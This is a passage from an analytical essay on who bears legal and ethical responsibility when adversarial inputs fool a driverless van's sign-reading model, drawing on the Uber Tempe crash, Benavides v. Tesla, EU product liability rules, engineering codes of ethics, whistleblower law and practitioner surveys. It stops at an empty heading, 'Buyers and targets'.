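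The remote operator in the stop sign case could easily end up in this position. Suppose the van approaches the junction at 11 metres per second, about 25 mph, and normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It would start to brake about 20 metres before the line. Until then, the operator can't tell whether the van has detected the sign. An emergency stop at 7 metres per second squared takes about 9 metres, which leaves about 11 metres, or one second, to notice that the van isn't slowing, decide what to do and press the brake. Any delay in the video link reduces that time. The company designed the operator's screen, and the operator would have longer to react if it listed each sign the van had detected.

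### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Nobody had attacked the car's software or its surroundings. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which at 45 mph is a distance of about 110 metres, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

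Uber's system could not brake in an emergency to soften a collision, and relied on the operator to do so. Uber had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Fortune (2019) reported that automated braking was off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

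The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews to a single safety driver less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told the board that its later software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

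The legal consequences fell mostly on Vasquez. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, WAMC (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. The Independent reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her July 2023 plea was to a felony that could become a misdemeanor if she completed the probation.

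Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact, so she had real control. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had removed the second crew member and turned off the Volvo's own automatic braking, and so depended on one person staying alert through long, uneventful stretches. It seems fair that she answered for her inattention, but much less fair that nobody at the company had to answer in court for relying so heavily on her attention.

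No court decided Uber's share of the responsibility. The settlement ended the family's claim, and the board does not assign fault. Federal law also bars its reports as evidence in a civil action for damages.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver of a car on Autopilot. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), which cites the American site Electrek, the driver, George McGee, had bent down to pick up his phone while his Model S was travelling at about 62 mph, and the car passed a stop sign and a red light. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent.

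The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

A jury has to make these percentages add up to 100 because it is dividing a sum of money, but one party's blame doesn't shrink because another is also at fault. If a second careless driver had helped cause the crash, Tesla's percentage might well have been lower, although its conduct would have been the same. Likewise, the supplier's carelessness doesn't make the managers in the stop sign case any less at fault.

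Tesla's appeal to the federal Eleventh Circuit was still pending on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla blamed the driver's recklessness and denied that any defect had caused the crash. In *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), the plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety. If they are right, Tesla's and the driver's shares of responsibility are not independent, because Tesla encouraged the behaviour that it now blames.

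A manufacturers' association argues that the $243 million Tesla verdict would punish car makers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $129 million.

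A driverless van has no equivalent of McGee. The remote operator works for the company, which normally has to pay for its employees' carelessness, so the company would not save money by blaming the operator, but it might by blaming the stranger. In a state that divides damages by share of fault, if a jury assigned the stranger 40 percent of a $1 million loss and nobody ever found him, the cyclist would be left $400,000 short. Some states prevent this by not letting a careless defendant reduce its share by pointing to someone else's deliberate wrongdoing.

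### Liability along the supply chain

The cyclist would not lose that $400,000 in the European Union, where a stranger's act doesn't reduce what a liable company owes. Under the new Directive, if a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the whole sum from either. If her losses are €500,000 and the supplier is bankrupt, the product's maker pays all of it. If both are solvent and national law puts the supplier's share at 40 percent, the product's maker can pay her in full and then recover €200,000 from the supplier.

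Unlike the company, the supplier is a component maker, so it escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's maker gave it. The cyclist's best argument against the company is that the van had no second check. That is a flaw in the van's design, so it is also the supplier's best defence. To hold the supplier liable as well, she would have to show that the model itself was less safe than the public could expect. She has little reason to try unless she doubts that the company can pay.

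American law draws a similar line. Under the Restatement, the seller of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration made the product defective. A supplier that only delivered a general-purpose model might therefore avoid liability that it would risk if its engineers had spent months fitting the model to the van. The rule could make a cautious supplier reluctant to help its customers, even though its engineers probably understand the model's weaknesses best.

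If the company took a free model from the internet, it may have nobody to share the cost with, because the Directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. Posting software in a public repository does not in itself make the supply commercial, but charging for it does, and so does asking for personal data, unless the developers use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The European Parliament and Council did not specify whether the exemption applies when a large technology company gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services.

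Firms can also shift the cost between themselves by contract, but no contract can limit what the cyclist recovers. The Directive expressly lets a small software supplier agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer will not reclaim from it the compensation the manufacturer has paid. Under EU rules, a small firm has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Partner and linked firms count towards these limits, so a large group can't use a small subsidiary to qualify. The supplier's size is judged when its software goes on the market, so the protection lasts even if the firm grows later. The Directive leaves reimbursement claims between larger firms to national law.

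Under such a waiver, the company in the example would bear the whole €500,000. This would give the supplier less reason to harden its model and the company more reason to test the model before buying it. That may be sensible here, because only the company could have added the map check.

### Paying victims without finding fault

Under all of these rules, the cyclist still has to prove a defect or carelessness, whereas a no-fault scheme would only require her to show that the van had injured her.

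After researchers fooled sign classifiers with altered stop signs, Van Uytsel and Vargas (2020) considered who should pay when such attacks cause harm, in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Blow to the Transportation Sharing Economy*. They rejected operator liability as unfair and preferred no-fault liability for the car maker, which they expected to keep makers careful and make the cost predictable. They also suggested building roads that help automated vehicles, so that cars would depend less on their cameras. But such roads would involve more firms, and they warned legislators not to let victims spend years in court against all of them.

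Cooper and colleagues also favour strict liability, because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from victims to the people best placed to prevent the harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi are more sceptical, because they think that stretching strict liability so that somebody is always responsible would be too punitive and would discourage innovation. They propose guarantee schemes modelled on those in finance, where a fund may repay depositors after a bank fails. The AI industry would pay for all or part of the schemes, which would compensate people whose lawsuits had little chance because the harm was unforeseeable or because suing was too expensive or complicated.

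A fund of this kind suits a responsibility gap better than a known weakness, because when nobody could have foreseen an attack, the fund doesn't protect a culprit. In the stop sign case, it would pay for harm from a risk that the managers knew about and chose to run. It could still help if the company went bankrupt. The Directive allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable firms can't pay.

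The main objection to no-fault payment is that it compensates victims without identifying who was at fault, which can weaken the incentive to fix anything. Suppose ten makers of equal size have 500,000 vehicles between them, and attacks cause $5 million of harm a year. A fund covers this with a levy of $10 per vehicle. One maker considers a cross-check that would cost it $300,000 a year and prevent $400,000 of the harm that its own vehicles cause. All ten makers would share the saving equally, so this maker's levy would fall by only $40,000 and it would lose $260,000 a year by fitting the check. If it had to pay for the harm its own vehicles cause, it would gain $100,000 a year.

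No-fault liability for each maker would avoid that problem, and so would a levy that rose as a maker's own safety record worsened. Neither would reveal what the managers knew, because a company that pays automatically doesn't have to explain itself at a trial. Ordinary lawsuits often fail to reveal it too, because companies can settle, as Uber did.

Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates compensation from the search for fault. When an approved self-driving vehicle injures someone while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The cyclist would not have to understand the model or prove a defect. An insurer that had paid her £400,000 would have a strong reason to ask who had known about the pattern, and could afford experts to find out. It might also settle privately with the company, in which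 case the engineer's report could remain secret.

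## What the individual engineer owes

A court can decide which firm pays the cyclist without deciding whether the engineer behaved well. In the stop sign case, the engineer found the weakness and reported it, and the managers put the vans into service without the fix. An engineer might have a duty to look for a weakness, to report it, to refuse to approve the release, or to go outside the firm. An engineer can do one of these well and fail at another.

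Three professional societies have written codes of ethics that cover these duties: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM); IEEE, whose members mostly work in electrical engineering and computing; and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States. The codes are not law. A society can discipline members who break its code, but many machine-learning engineers never join a society.

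### Looking for the weakness

ACM (2018) asks computing professionals to take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine-learning systems, and to protect systems against deliberate misuse as well as accidents. NSPE expects engineers to keep up with the technical literature. An engineer who builds a system that reads road signs and has never heard of adversarial stickers would have trouble defending that ignorance under either code.

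Nobody can search for every possible attack, so the duty needs a limit. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi suggests that a reasonable developer knows the commonly used techniques but need not apply research that is not yet well established in practice. Researchers published the stop sign sticker attack in 2017, so an engineer working on a sign reader today should test the reader against it. It would be much harsher to blame the engineer for missing the projected stripes that the University of Florida described in 2026.

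The duty also depends on the job. An engineer who trains the sign reader has to think about attacks, but a colleague who writes the delivery booking page does not. Engineers who don't know how to test for attacks should tell their employer, because the ACM requires professionals to disclose when they lack the expertise for a task.

The engineer in the stop sign case met this duty, at least for the model. It is less clear whether anyone had the job of testing the pattern on a complete van.

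### Reporting it

IEEE members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public". ACM's code has a similar rule. NSPE's ethics board gives more detail in its published opinions on particular situations.

One of these opinions, case 16-5, concerns driverless cars. In NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, an engineer on a risk assessment team advises a car manufacturer. The team has to consider what a car should do when it can't avoid a crash. It could put its passengers' safety first, or hit a telephone pole and injure some of them to spare a cyclist's life.

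The board took most of its reasoning from an earlier opinion, case 96-4, about software for nuclear, air and water facilities. The software had passed the existing tests, but the engineer knew of draft standards that it might not meet. Further tests would be expensive and delay the software by at least six months. The board decided that the engineer should recommend the tests on technical grounds alone. The company should weigh cost, delay and jobs separately, after receiving a clear technical report on what was at stake.

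The board applied this to the driverless car and concluded that the engineer must participate fully in the team, state every safety concern clearly and look for technical ways to reduce the risks. If necessary, the engineer should propose further study before anyone uses the system. The board also held that the engineer must tell the team that the vehicle's main ethical obligation is to minimise harm, so that the fewest people are affected. The board gave little argument for this last requirement. Counting only the number of people harmed could favour killing one cyclist over injuring three passengers, which the board presumably did not intend.

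In the stop sign case, a good report would have stated how often the pattern worked, in what conditions, and whether anyone had tried it on the whole van. It would also have recommended a fix without softening the recommendation to suit the launch date. If the engineer wrote only that "the model has some robustness issues", the managers could fairly say they had not understood the danger, and the engineer would share the blame for that.

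Neither opinion covers an employer that receives a clear report and then makes a bad decision.

### Refusing to approve the release

NSPE tells engineers to approve only documents that are "in conformity with applicable standards". If an employer insists that an engineer approve a document that does not conform, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

This rule is less useful for a sign reader than for a bridge, because few vehicle standards specify how robust a product has to be. The van might meet all of them and still miss the stop sign. An engineer would have to rely on the more general duty to put public safety first. The ACM is slightly more helpful. It advises that when misuse or harm is predictable, "the best option may be to not implement the system".

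An engineer's refusal to sign can also block a launch only if the launch requires that signature, and nothing in the stop sign case shows that it did. Without that requirement, a refusal would have been a protest that the managers could ignore. If the signature was required, signing an unqualified statement that the van was safe would have contradicted the engineer's own report. An honest engineer could still have approved the van for limited use, such as on routes where every stop sign appeared on a map that the van checked.

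A structural engineer's refusal carries more weight, because the law often requires a licensed engineer's seal on the plans before anyone can build. The law generally doesn't require a comparable seal on a vision model, so the managers could have asked someone else to sign.

### Going outside the firm

The codes differ most on the duty to report dangers. NSPE requires engineers whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property to notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". ACM leaves more to the engineer's judgment. It accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act, but warns that careless reports can do harm. IEEE's members promise to disclose dangers, but the code does not specify to whom.

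In an older opinion, NSPE said the engineer should first try to resolve the matter inside the firm, then tell the employer that they will report it to outsiders, and only then go to the client and the authorities. In another case about an engineer who gives expert testimony, NSPE advised taking a good-faith concern about a company's product to the appropriate government agency.

Once the vans in the stop sign case are on the road, postponing the fix is no different from overruling the engineer, though the managers might say otherwise, because people are then exposed to the danger the fix was meant to remove. An engineer bound by NSPE's code would probably have had to tell the safety regulator, while an ACM member could have chosen whether to do so.

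In a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, the philosopher Richard De George proposed a more forgiving test. He thought engineers may go public if a product threatens serious harm, they have told their superior, and they have tried every channel inside the company. They are obliged to go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to believe that doing so will prevent the harm. He thought morality does not require engineers to sacrifice their careers when it would achieve nothing.

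The engineer in the stop sign case could probably prove the weakness by showing the pattern to the model. Under De George's test, the duty was compulsory only if the engineer had appealed above the managers, perhaps to the board, and the regulator would have acted. Reporting privately to the regulator would have been much better than posting the pattern online, where somebody like the stranger could print it.

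Engineers have good reason to fear the consequences of reporting safety flaws. Salvador Castro, an engineer at Air-Shields, found a flaw in an infant incubator that the company could have fixed cheaply. The company chose not to, and fired him when he threatened to tell the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Engineering Ethics*. IEEE's society on the social implications of technology gave him an award in 2001. *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a critical submission to IEEE, counts his case among three major ethical disputes in which IEEE supported engineers before 2005. In all three, IEEE helped only after employers had fired the engineers. IEEE later restricted such support.

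### What makes an occupation a profession in law

In American injury law, whether a defendant counts as a professional can determine who sets the standard of care. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can find that a whole industry's usual practice is careless, as Judge Learned Hand found of tug owners who did not supply radios. In a malpractice case against a doctor or lawyer, the jury generally has to accept the profession's customs and decide only whether the defendant departed from them, usually with the help of expert witnesses. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school of thought has met the standard.

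Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that the customary standard of care for professionals can be stricter or looser than the ordinary one, because a profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would. He also argues that degrees, licences and codes of ethics do not make an occupation a profession for this purpose. Courts have sometimes stopped deferring even to licensed architects and engineers, and applied ordinary reasonable care. Claims of "computer malpractice" have mostly failed in American courts.

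Liability can also shift away from a manufacturer when a skilled professional, such as a doctor, stands between it and the user. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes doctrines under which that professional can break the chain of causation. This makes sense if the doctor can catch the product's mistakes, but less so if the scan contains an alteration that no doctor could see. Even then, a doctor who examined the scan independently might still reject the classifier's answer.

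### Why few machine-learning engineers have a licence

US states license engineers, but most exempt people who design products for a manufacturer that employs them. An engineer who designs a car's brakes for its maker usually doesn't need the licence required to offer bridge designs to the public. Most people who build sign readers would therefore need no licence even if their state treated the work as engineering.

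The United States tried a licensing exam for software engineers and gave it up. NCEES, which runs the exams for the state boards, first offered it in 2013. After five sittings, only 81 people had taken it. A committee recommended ending the exam, and the board agreed in February 2018. In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 317 for chemical engineering (NSPE, 2018). Tim Miller, the NCEES director of exam services, said it was hard to persuade people to take an exam for work that the boards did not regulate.

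The entry requirements were another obstacle. Candidates first had to pass an exam in the fundamentals of engineering, and IEEE-USA noted that many competent software engineers had not studied for it. Software engineers can still qualify through the computer engineering exam, which covers software design and quality assurance. Passing it shows general competence, but not the ability to test a classifier against adversarial inputs.

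Some computing experts opposed licensing from the beginning. In 1999 ACM's council argued that knowledge and practice in software engineering were still too immature for it. The same objection is now central to the debate about machine learning.

### How Canada regulates software engineering

Canada protects the word "engineer" much more strictly. Engineers Canada, the regulators' national organisation, reports that every provincial and territorial regulator signed a letter in July 2022 stating that people may not call themselves software engineers without a licence. The regulators also control the practice of engineering, which Engineers Canada's *Engineering regulators reiterate licensure requirements* defines as work that requires engineering principles and concerns the safeguarding of life, health, property, economic interests, the public welfare or the environment.

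Alberta has relaxed the rule on the title "software engineer". Its regulator, APEGA, asked a court to stop the technology companies Getty Images and Jobber from calling employees software engineers. The court refused in November 2023 because it found that the employees were not practising engineering, according to Mondaq's *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation*. The province also changed its law so that anyone in the technology industry can use the title. APEGA (2024) reported that the Court of Appeal then considered the dispute moot, and that the exemption covers only this title. The Logic reports that Ontario has continued to enforce its rule with cease-and-desist letters.

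APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023) states that people who practise engineering in Alberta's technology industry still need a licence, whatever they call themselves, and that companies providing engineering services need a permit. A vision model that determines whether a van stops for a sign clearly concerns the safeguarding of life. If building it requires engineering principles, the engineer in the stop sign case might need a licence in Alberta, and would then answer to APEGA as well as to the managers.

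Engineering societies in the United States and Canada want licensed engineers involved in driverless vehicles. NSPE's *Driving the Future* calls for people with the "ethical and safety sensitivities" of licensed engineers to pay attention to the technology while it is still new. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026) describes the central challenge as keeping human accountability at the foundation of all engineering work. The societies have an interest in the outcome because they represent licensed engineers, but they may still be right about safety.

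### Should AI developers face malpractice claims?

Choi has made the most detailed case about whether courts should treat AI developers as professionals. His argument runs as follows:

1. Courts should defer to an occupation's customs if its work depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, if competent work still leads to serious harm, and if society needs the service anyway.
2. Machine learning depends partly on judgment. Developers choose data and training settings largely by trial and error, but within a fairly narrow range, and they can measure the results better than other programmers can.
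3. Competent work in machine learning still leads to serious harm.
4. Society does not yet depend on AI as it depends on medicine or law.
5. Courts should therefore apply strict liability for now. If AI becomes essential, they should move to the customary standard where experts still disagree, and to ordinary reasonable care where experts come to agree.

The first premise rests on the worry that when a patient dies or a client loses a case, a jury that sees only the bad outcome may blame the doctor or lawyer even if they did everything right. If that happened often, fewer people would offer a service that everyone needs.

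Adversarial attacks are Choi's main example of harm that a developer may have a duty to prevent even though it comes from someone else's misuse. He expects claimants to struggle to prove that a particular attack was both foreseeable and fixable beforehand. The cyclist would find this easier than most, because the engineer predicted the attack in writing and the managers postponed a fix.

Choi's fourth premise has aged the most since he wrote, because far more people and businesses now use AI. But widespread use of chatbots does not make driverless delivery essential, since a person can still deliver parcels by van. A reviewer in Jotwell agrees with Choi that strict liability is preferable in the near term.

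A common objection is that a field without settled methods can't supply a professional standard. An expert witness can testify that a surgeon departed from accepted practice only if one exists. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues found no established practice for protecting products against adversarial inputs, so an engineer who did nothing might not have violated any professional standard.

Choi answers that disagreement is the reason to defer to custom, since a single standard of reasonable care would be too hard to define. He thinks courts can still hold people liable for obviously unacceptable practices, and he suggests that experts list them. This approach works well for gross failures, such as releasing a sign reader without any testing. It doesn't help much in deciding whether a van needs a map check, because some competent engineers would probably leave the check out.

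Sharma (2025) answers this objection by arguing that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession, because a profession would force the field to mature. Under her proposal, engineers would need licences to build commercial AI products, they would write binding technical and ethical standards together, and their peers could discipline them. She points to the hundreds of AI tools that developers built during the COVID-19 pandemic, some in four weeks. Studies found basic errors in how developers trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for real patients, although hospitals were already using some.

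Sharma's proposal would give the stop sign engineer more power to refuse, because a manager could not easily replace a licensed engineer with someone unlicensed. But it would take years, and the standards would still depend on research that has not solved the problem. The customary standard could also hurt the cyclist, because if no other van maker used a map check, the company could cite that custom as a defence, and the jury could not decide that the whole industry was careless.

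### Why the cyclist sues the company

The cyclist could name the engineer in her lawsuit, since employees generally remain liable for their own careless acts, but she would have little reason to. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, as Choi explains, and it has more money and usually has insurance. To sue the employer, she also doesn't need to prove which employee made the mistake. She could not bring a defect claim against the engineer, because such claims apply to businesses that make or sell products.

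Suing this engineer would be a poor tactic as well. The report shows that the engineer looked for a danger and warned about it, so it would be hard to identify a careless act. A lawsuit would also turn the cyclist's best witness into an opponent.

Even if a plaintiff won a lawsuit against an engineer, the engineer might not have to pay. California, for example, requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells engineers to accept personal responsibility for their work, but allows them to seek this kind of protection for anything short of gross negligence.

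An engineer's legal position could change if companies used more contractors. Choi warns that an AI company might try to avoid liability by outsourcing work such as cleaning data. If courts instead treated developers as professionals, each might need malpractice insurance, which insurers did not yet sell to AI developers when Choi wrote in 2024. Insurers would have to guess at prices at first, because nobody knows how often attackers injure people.

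### When criminal law reaches an engineer

Criminal law poses the greatest personal risk to engineers, because an employer can't go to prison in an employee's place. The best-known recent convictions in the car industry came from the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

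James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in Detroit. In 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, more than prosecutors had requested. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who misled American regulators, received seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

These were crimes of deceit, because the software did what its designers wanted and the company lied about it to regulators and customers. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the pollution had injured any particular person. In the stop sign case, nobody wanted the van to miss the sign, and an unrepaired weakness is not in itself a lie. It could become part of one if the managers told a regulator that they knew of no such weakness, or if the engineer agreed to remove the failed tests from a safety report. Liang's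 sentence shows that an engineer who works on a deception gets little protection from the fact that the company wanted it.

A closer comparison is General Motors, where in 2002 an engineer approved an ignition switch that he knew fell short of the company's specification. The switch could turn off while a car was moving, which disabled the airbags, and a compensation fund later linked it to 124 deaths. Prosecutors charged the company, but no individual, with concealing the defect from its regulator and customers. The charges again concerned deceit, and in 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle them.

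If somebody dies, a prosecutor can consider manslaughter or negligent homicide without proving that anyone lied. American law usually requires recklessness or a gross departure from reasonable care, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough. A manager who read a clear warning and launched anyway would be at much greater legal risk than the engineer who wrote it. But the Uber case suggests that prosecutors may prefer a simpler case, since they charged the test driver and nobody who had designed the system or its supervision.

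In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), an article on self-driving cars and criminal law, Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend argue that a car can't be guilty of a crime because it can't reflect on what it has done or understand punishment as blame. Attention therefore returns to the people behind it.

Criminal liability is easy to settle when a developer intends harm. Negligence is harder. Everyone knows that a learning machine may behave unpredictably, so a developer can't plead that the harm was unforeseeable. But if that were enough for guilt, every serious accident involving a self-driving car could make its developers criminally liable, and few people would build one.

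Gless and her co-authors propose limiting criminal liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures to control the risks of such machines, because a society that wants the benefits has to accept some of the risks. An attack that no feasible check could have stopped would be an accepted risk of driverless vans. Failing to add a map check that managers knew was missing and could afford would be much harder to excuse. The engineer had taken the only measure we know was available to an employee without a budget.

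US law on medical devices is tougher on people with authority. Under *United States v. Park* (1975), an executive who had the power to prevent or correct a company's violation of federal food and drug law can be guilty of a minor offence, even without knowing about the violation. In 2011, four executives of the device maker Synthes received sentences of five to nine months after the company ran unauthorised tests of a bone cement on patients. An engineer who can't stop a shipment is unlikely to face this kind of charge.

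### Protection for engineers who report

US law would give the engineer in the stop sign case good protection on paper. Since 2012 a federal statute has barred vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing employees who report a vehicle defect to their employer or to the Department of Transportation. An employee who is punished anyway can seek reinstatement and back pay.

A second programme pays people who report safety faults. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told American regulators in 2016 about faults in the company's engines, and Hyundai fired him. In 2021 the US government awarded him more than $24 million from the penalties Hyundai and Kia had paid. Most engineers can't count on such a reward, because it requires penalties of more than $1 million, and a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone may lead to none.

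The American protection has several gaps:

- It covers reports to the employer and the government, but not to the press.
- An employee has only 180 days to complain about retaliation, and may wait much longer for a result.
- An engineer at the supplier of the vision model might have to argue that a software firm is a parts supplier.
- It applies only to vehicles. An engineer like Castro, who works on medical devices, would still depend mostly on state law.

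The engineer might also doubt whether a model that works well on ordinary signs has a "defect". A lawyer would probably advise that a reasonable belief is enough, but an engineer who is wrong about this could lose their job and have no remedy.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers product safety and transport safety, and lets workers go straight to an authority without reporting internally first. If they go public, they generally keep protection only if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, but most of the rules for vehicles require a process, and a company can follow the process and still sell a vehicle that is vulnerable to adversarial inputs. An engineer who reports that vulnerability may therefore not be protected. British law fits this situation better because, since 1999, it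 has protected workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

All of these laws mainly help people after an employer has punished them. None of them forces a company to fix the weakness.

### Knowledge without authority

The argument for holding engineers personally responsible starts from what they know. In the stop sign case, the engineer was the first at the company to discover that the pattern worked. The cyclist could not have known, and the regulator could find out only if somebody spoke up. Sharma therefore wants to regulate the individual engineer, who makes the choices that later cause harm and can change them before anyone gets hurt. If people who understand a danger owe nothing to those it threatens, a company can keep its managers ignorant and everyone can claim innocence.

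The first argument against holding this engineer responsible is that they could not move the launch date, pay for a map or take the vans off the road. Sharma herself writes that AI engineers act on the orders of companies that want profit. Punishing engineers for their managers' decision would create another of Elish's moral crumple zones, with the engineer taking the blame instead of the operator. The ACM recognises this difference in power and expects more of leaders than of other professionals.

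Personal liability could also discourage engineers from testing for weaknesses, because finding one could expose them to prosecution or a lawsuit. A rule that punished only people who knew of a weakness would make this worse. A better rule would also hold an engineer working on a sign reader responsible for skipping the well-known tests, and would protect anyone who ran them and reported the results honestly.

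Neither argument supports treating all four duties alike. Looking and reporting require knowledge and some time, which the engineer had, so it is fair to demand them in full. Refusing approval matters only if the company has given the engineer real power to stop the release. Going to the regulator requires no authority inside the firm, but it can end the engineer's career. It is easier to demand where the law protects whistleblowers.

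On the known facts, the engineer deserves credit for the report and no blame for the managers' decision. It is fair to ask what the engineer did in the eight months before the accident. If the engineer saw the vans enter service unrepaired, knew that the managers would not reconsider, and could have called a regulator under a statute that forbids retaliation, silence would be hard to defend. It would still be a much smaller failing than the managers', because they could have kept the vans off the road.

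## Why development teams put robustness off

In the stop sign case, the managers postponed the fix to protect a launch date. Other companies leave their models undefended for more ordinary reasons, often without anyone deciding to. Researchers have learned this mainly by asking people who build and protect machine-learning systems. Few of those people made products that could injure someone, so their answers are better evidence about software companies in general than about makers of vehicles and medical devices.

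### What practitioners have told researchers

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews conducted for Microsoft with the people who built models and handled security at 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI mattered, but only six were ready to assign staff to address adversarial attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most. None named a physical attack, perhaps because none of them made cars or drones. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity firms, so ordinary companies probably think about attackers less than this sample suggests.

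In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their systems and talk through the threats. Most did not understand the attacks well enough to protect a product, and they sometimes went from discussing altered inputs to discussing cryptographic keys. Every company in the study had fewer than 200 employees because two large multinationals refused to take part after assessing the risk to themselves.

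Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, give the fullest account of the obstacles. They recruited 21 practitioners, nearly all through the freelancing platform Upwork, and did not mention security beforehand, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had built a defence against it. None listed driverless vehicles or medical devices among their work, and the researchers warn against generalising from so few people.

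Surveys reach more people in less depth. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered or feared. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners about who could access their companies' data and models. Companies may have changed since these studies.

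Newer studies are either small or less specific. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity. They report that people with a security background worried more about attacks, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. But one of the two machine-learning results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056, against 0.05), and with so few people, one different answer might have changed that. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, but asked about ethics in general.

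*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the recent survey closest to the stop sign case. The 100 respondents test or study driverless systems, and 59 percent of them are from research institutes.

### Few recorded attacks

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3 percent of practitioners said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Most of their descriptions concerned data breaches, stolen computing power or nothing identifiable, and only five described attacks on machine learning. Two of the five involved image recognition errors that had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. About half of all respondents thought an attack on their own systems was unlikely in the next year.

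The low count of known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because hardly anyone was looking for them. None of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of industry, academic, legal and government experts, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) add that companies may lack both the skill to identify attacks and any incentive to disclose them. Low priority therefore helps to keep the count low, which a manager could reasonably take as a sign that attacks are rare and a reason to keep the priority low.

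### Buyers and targets

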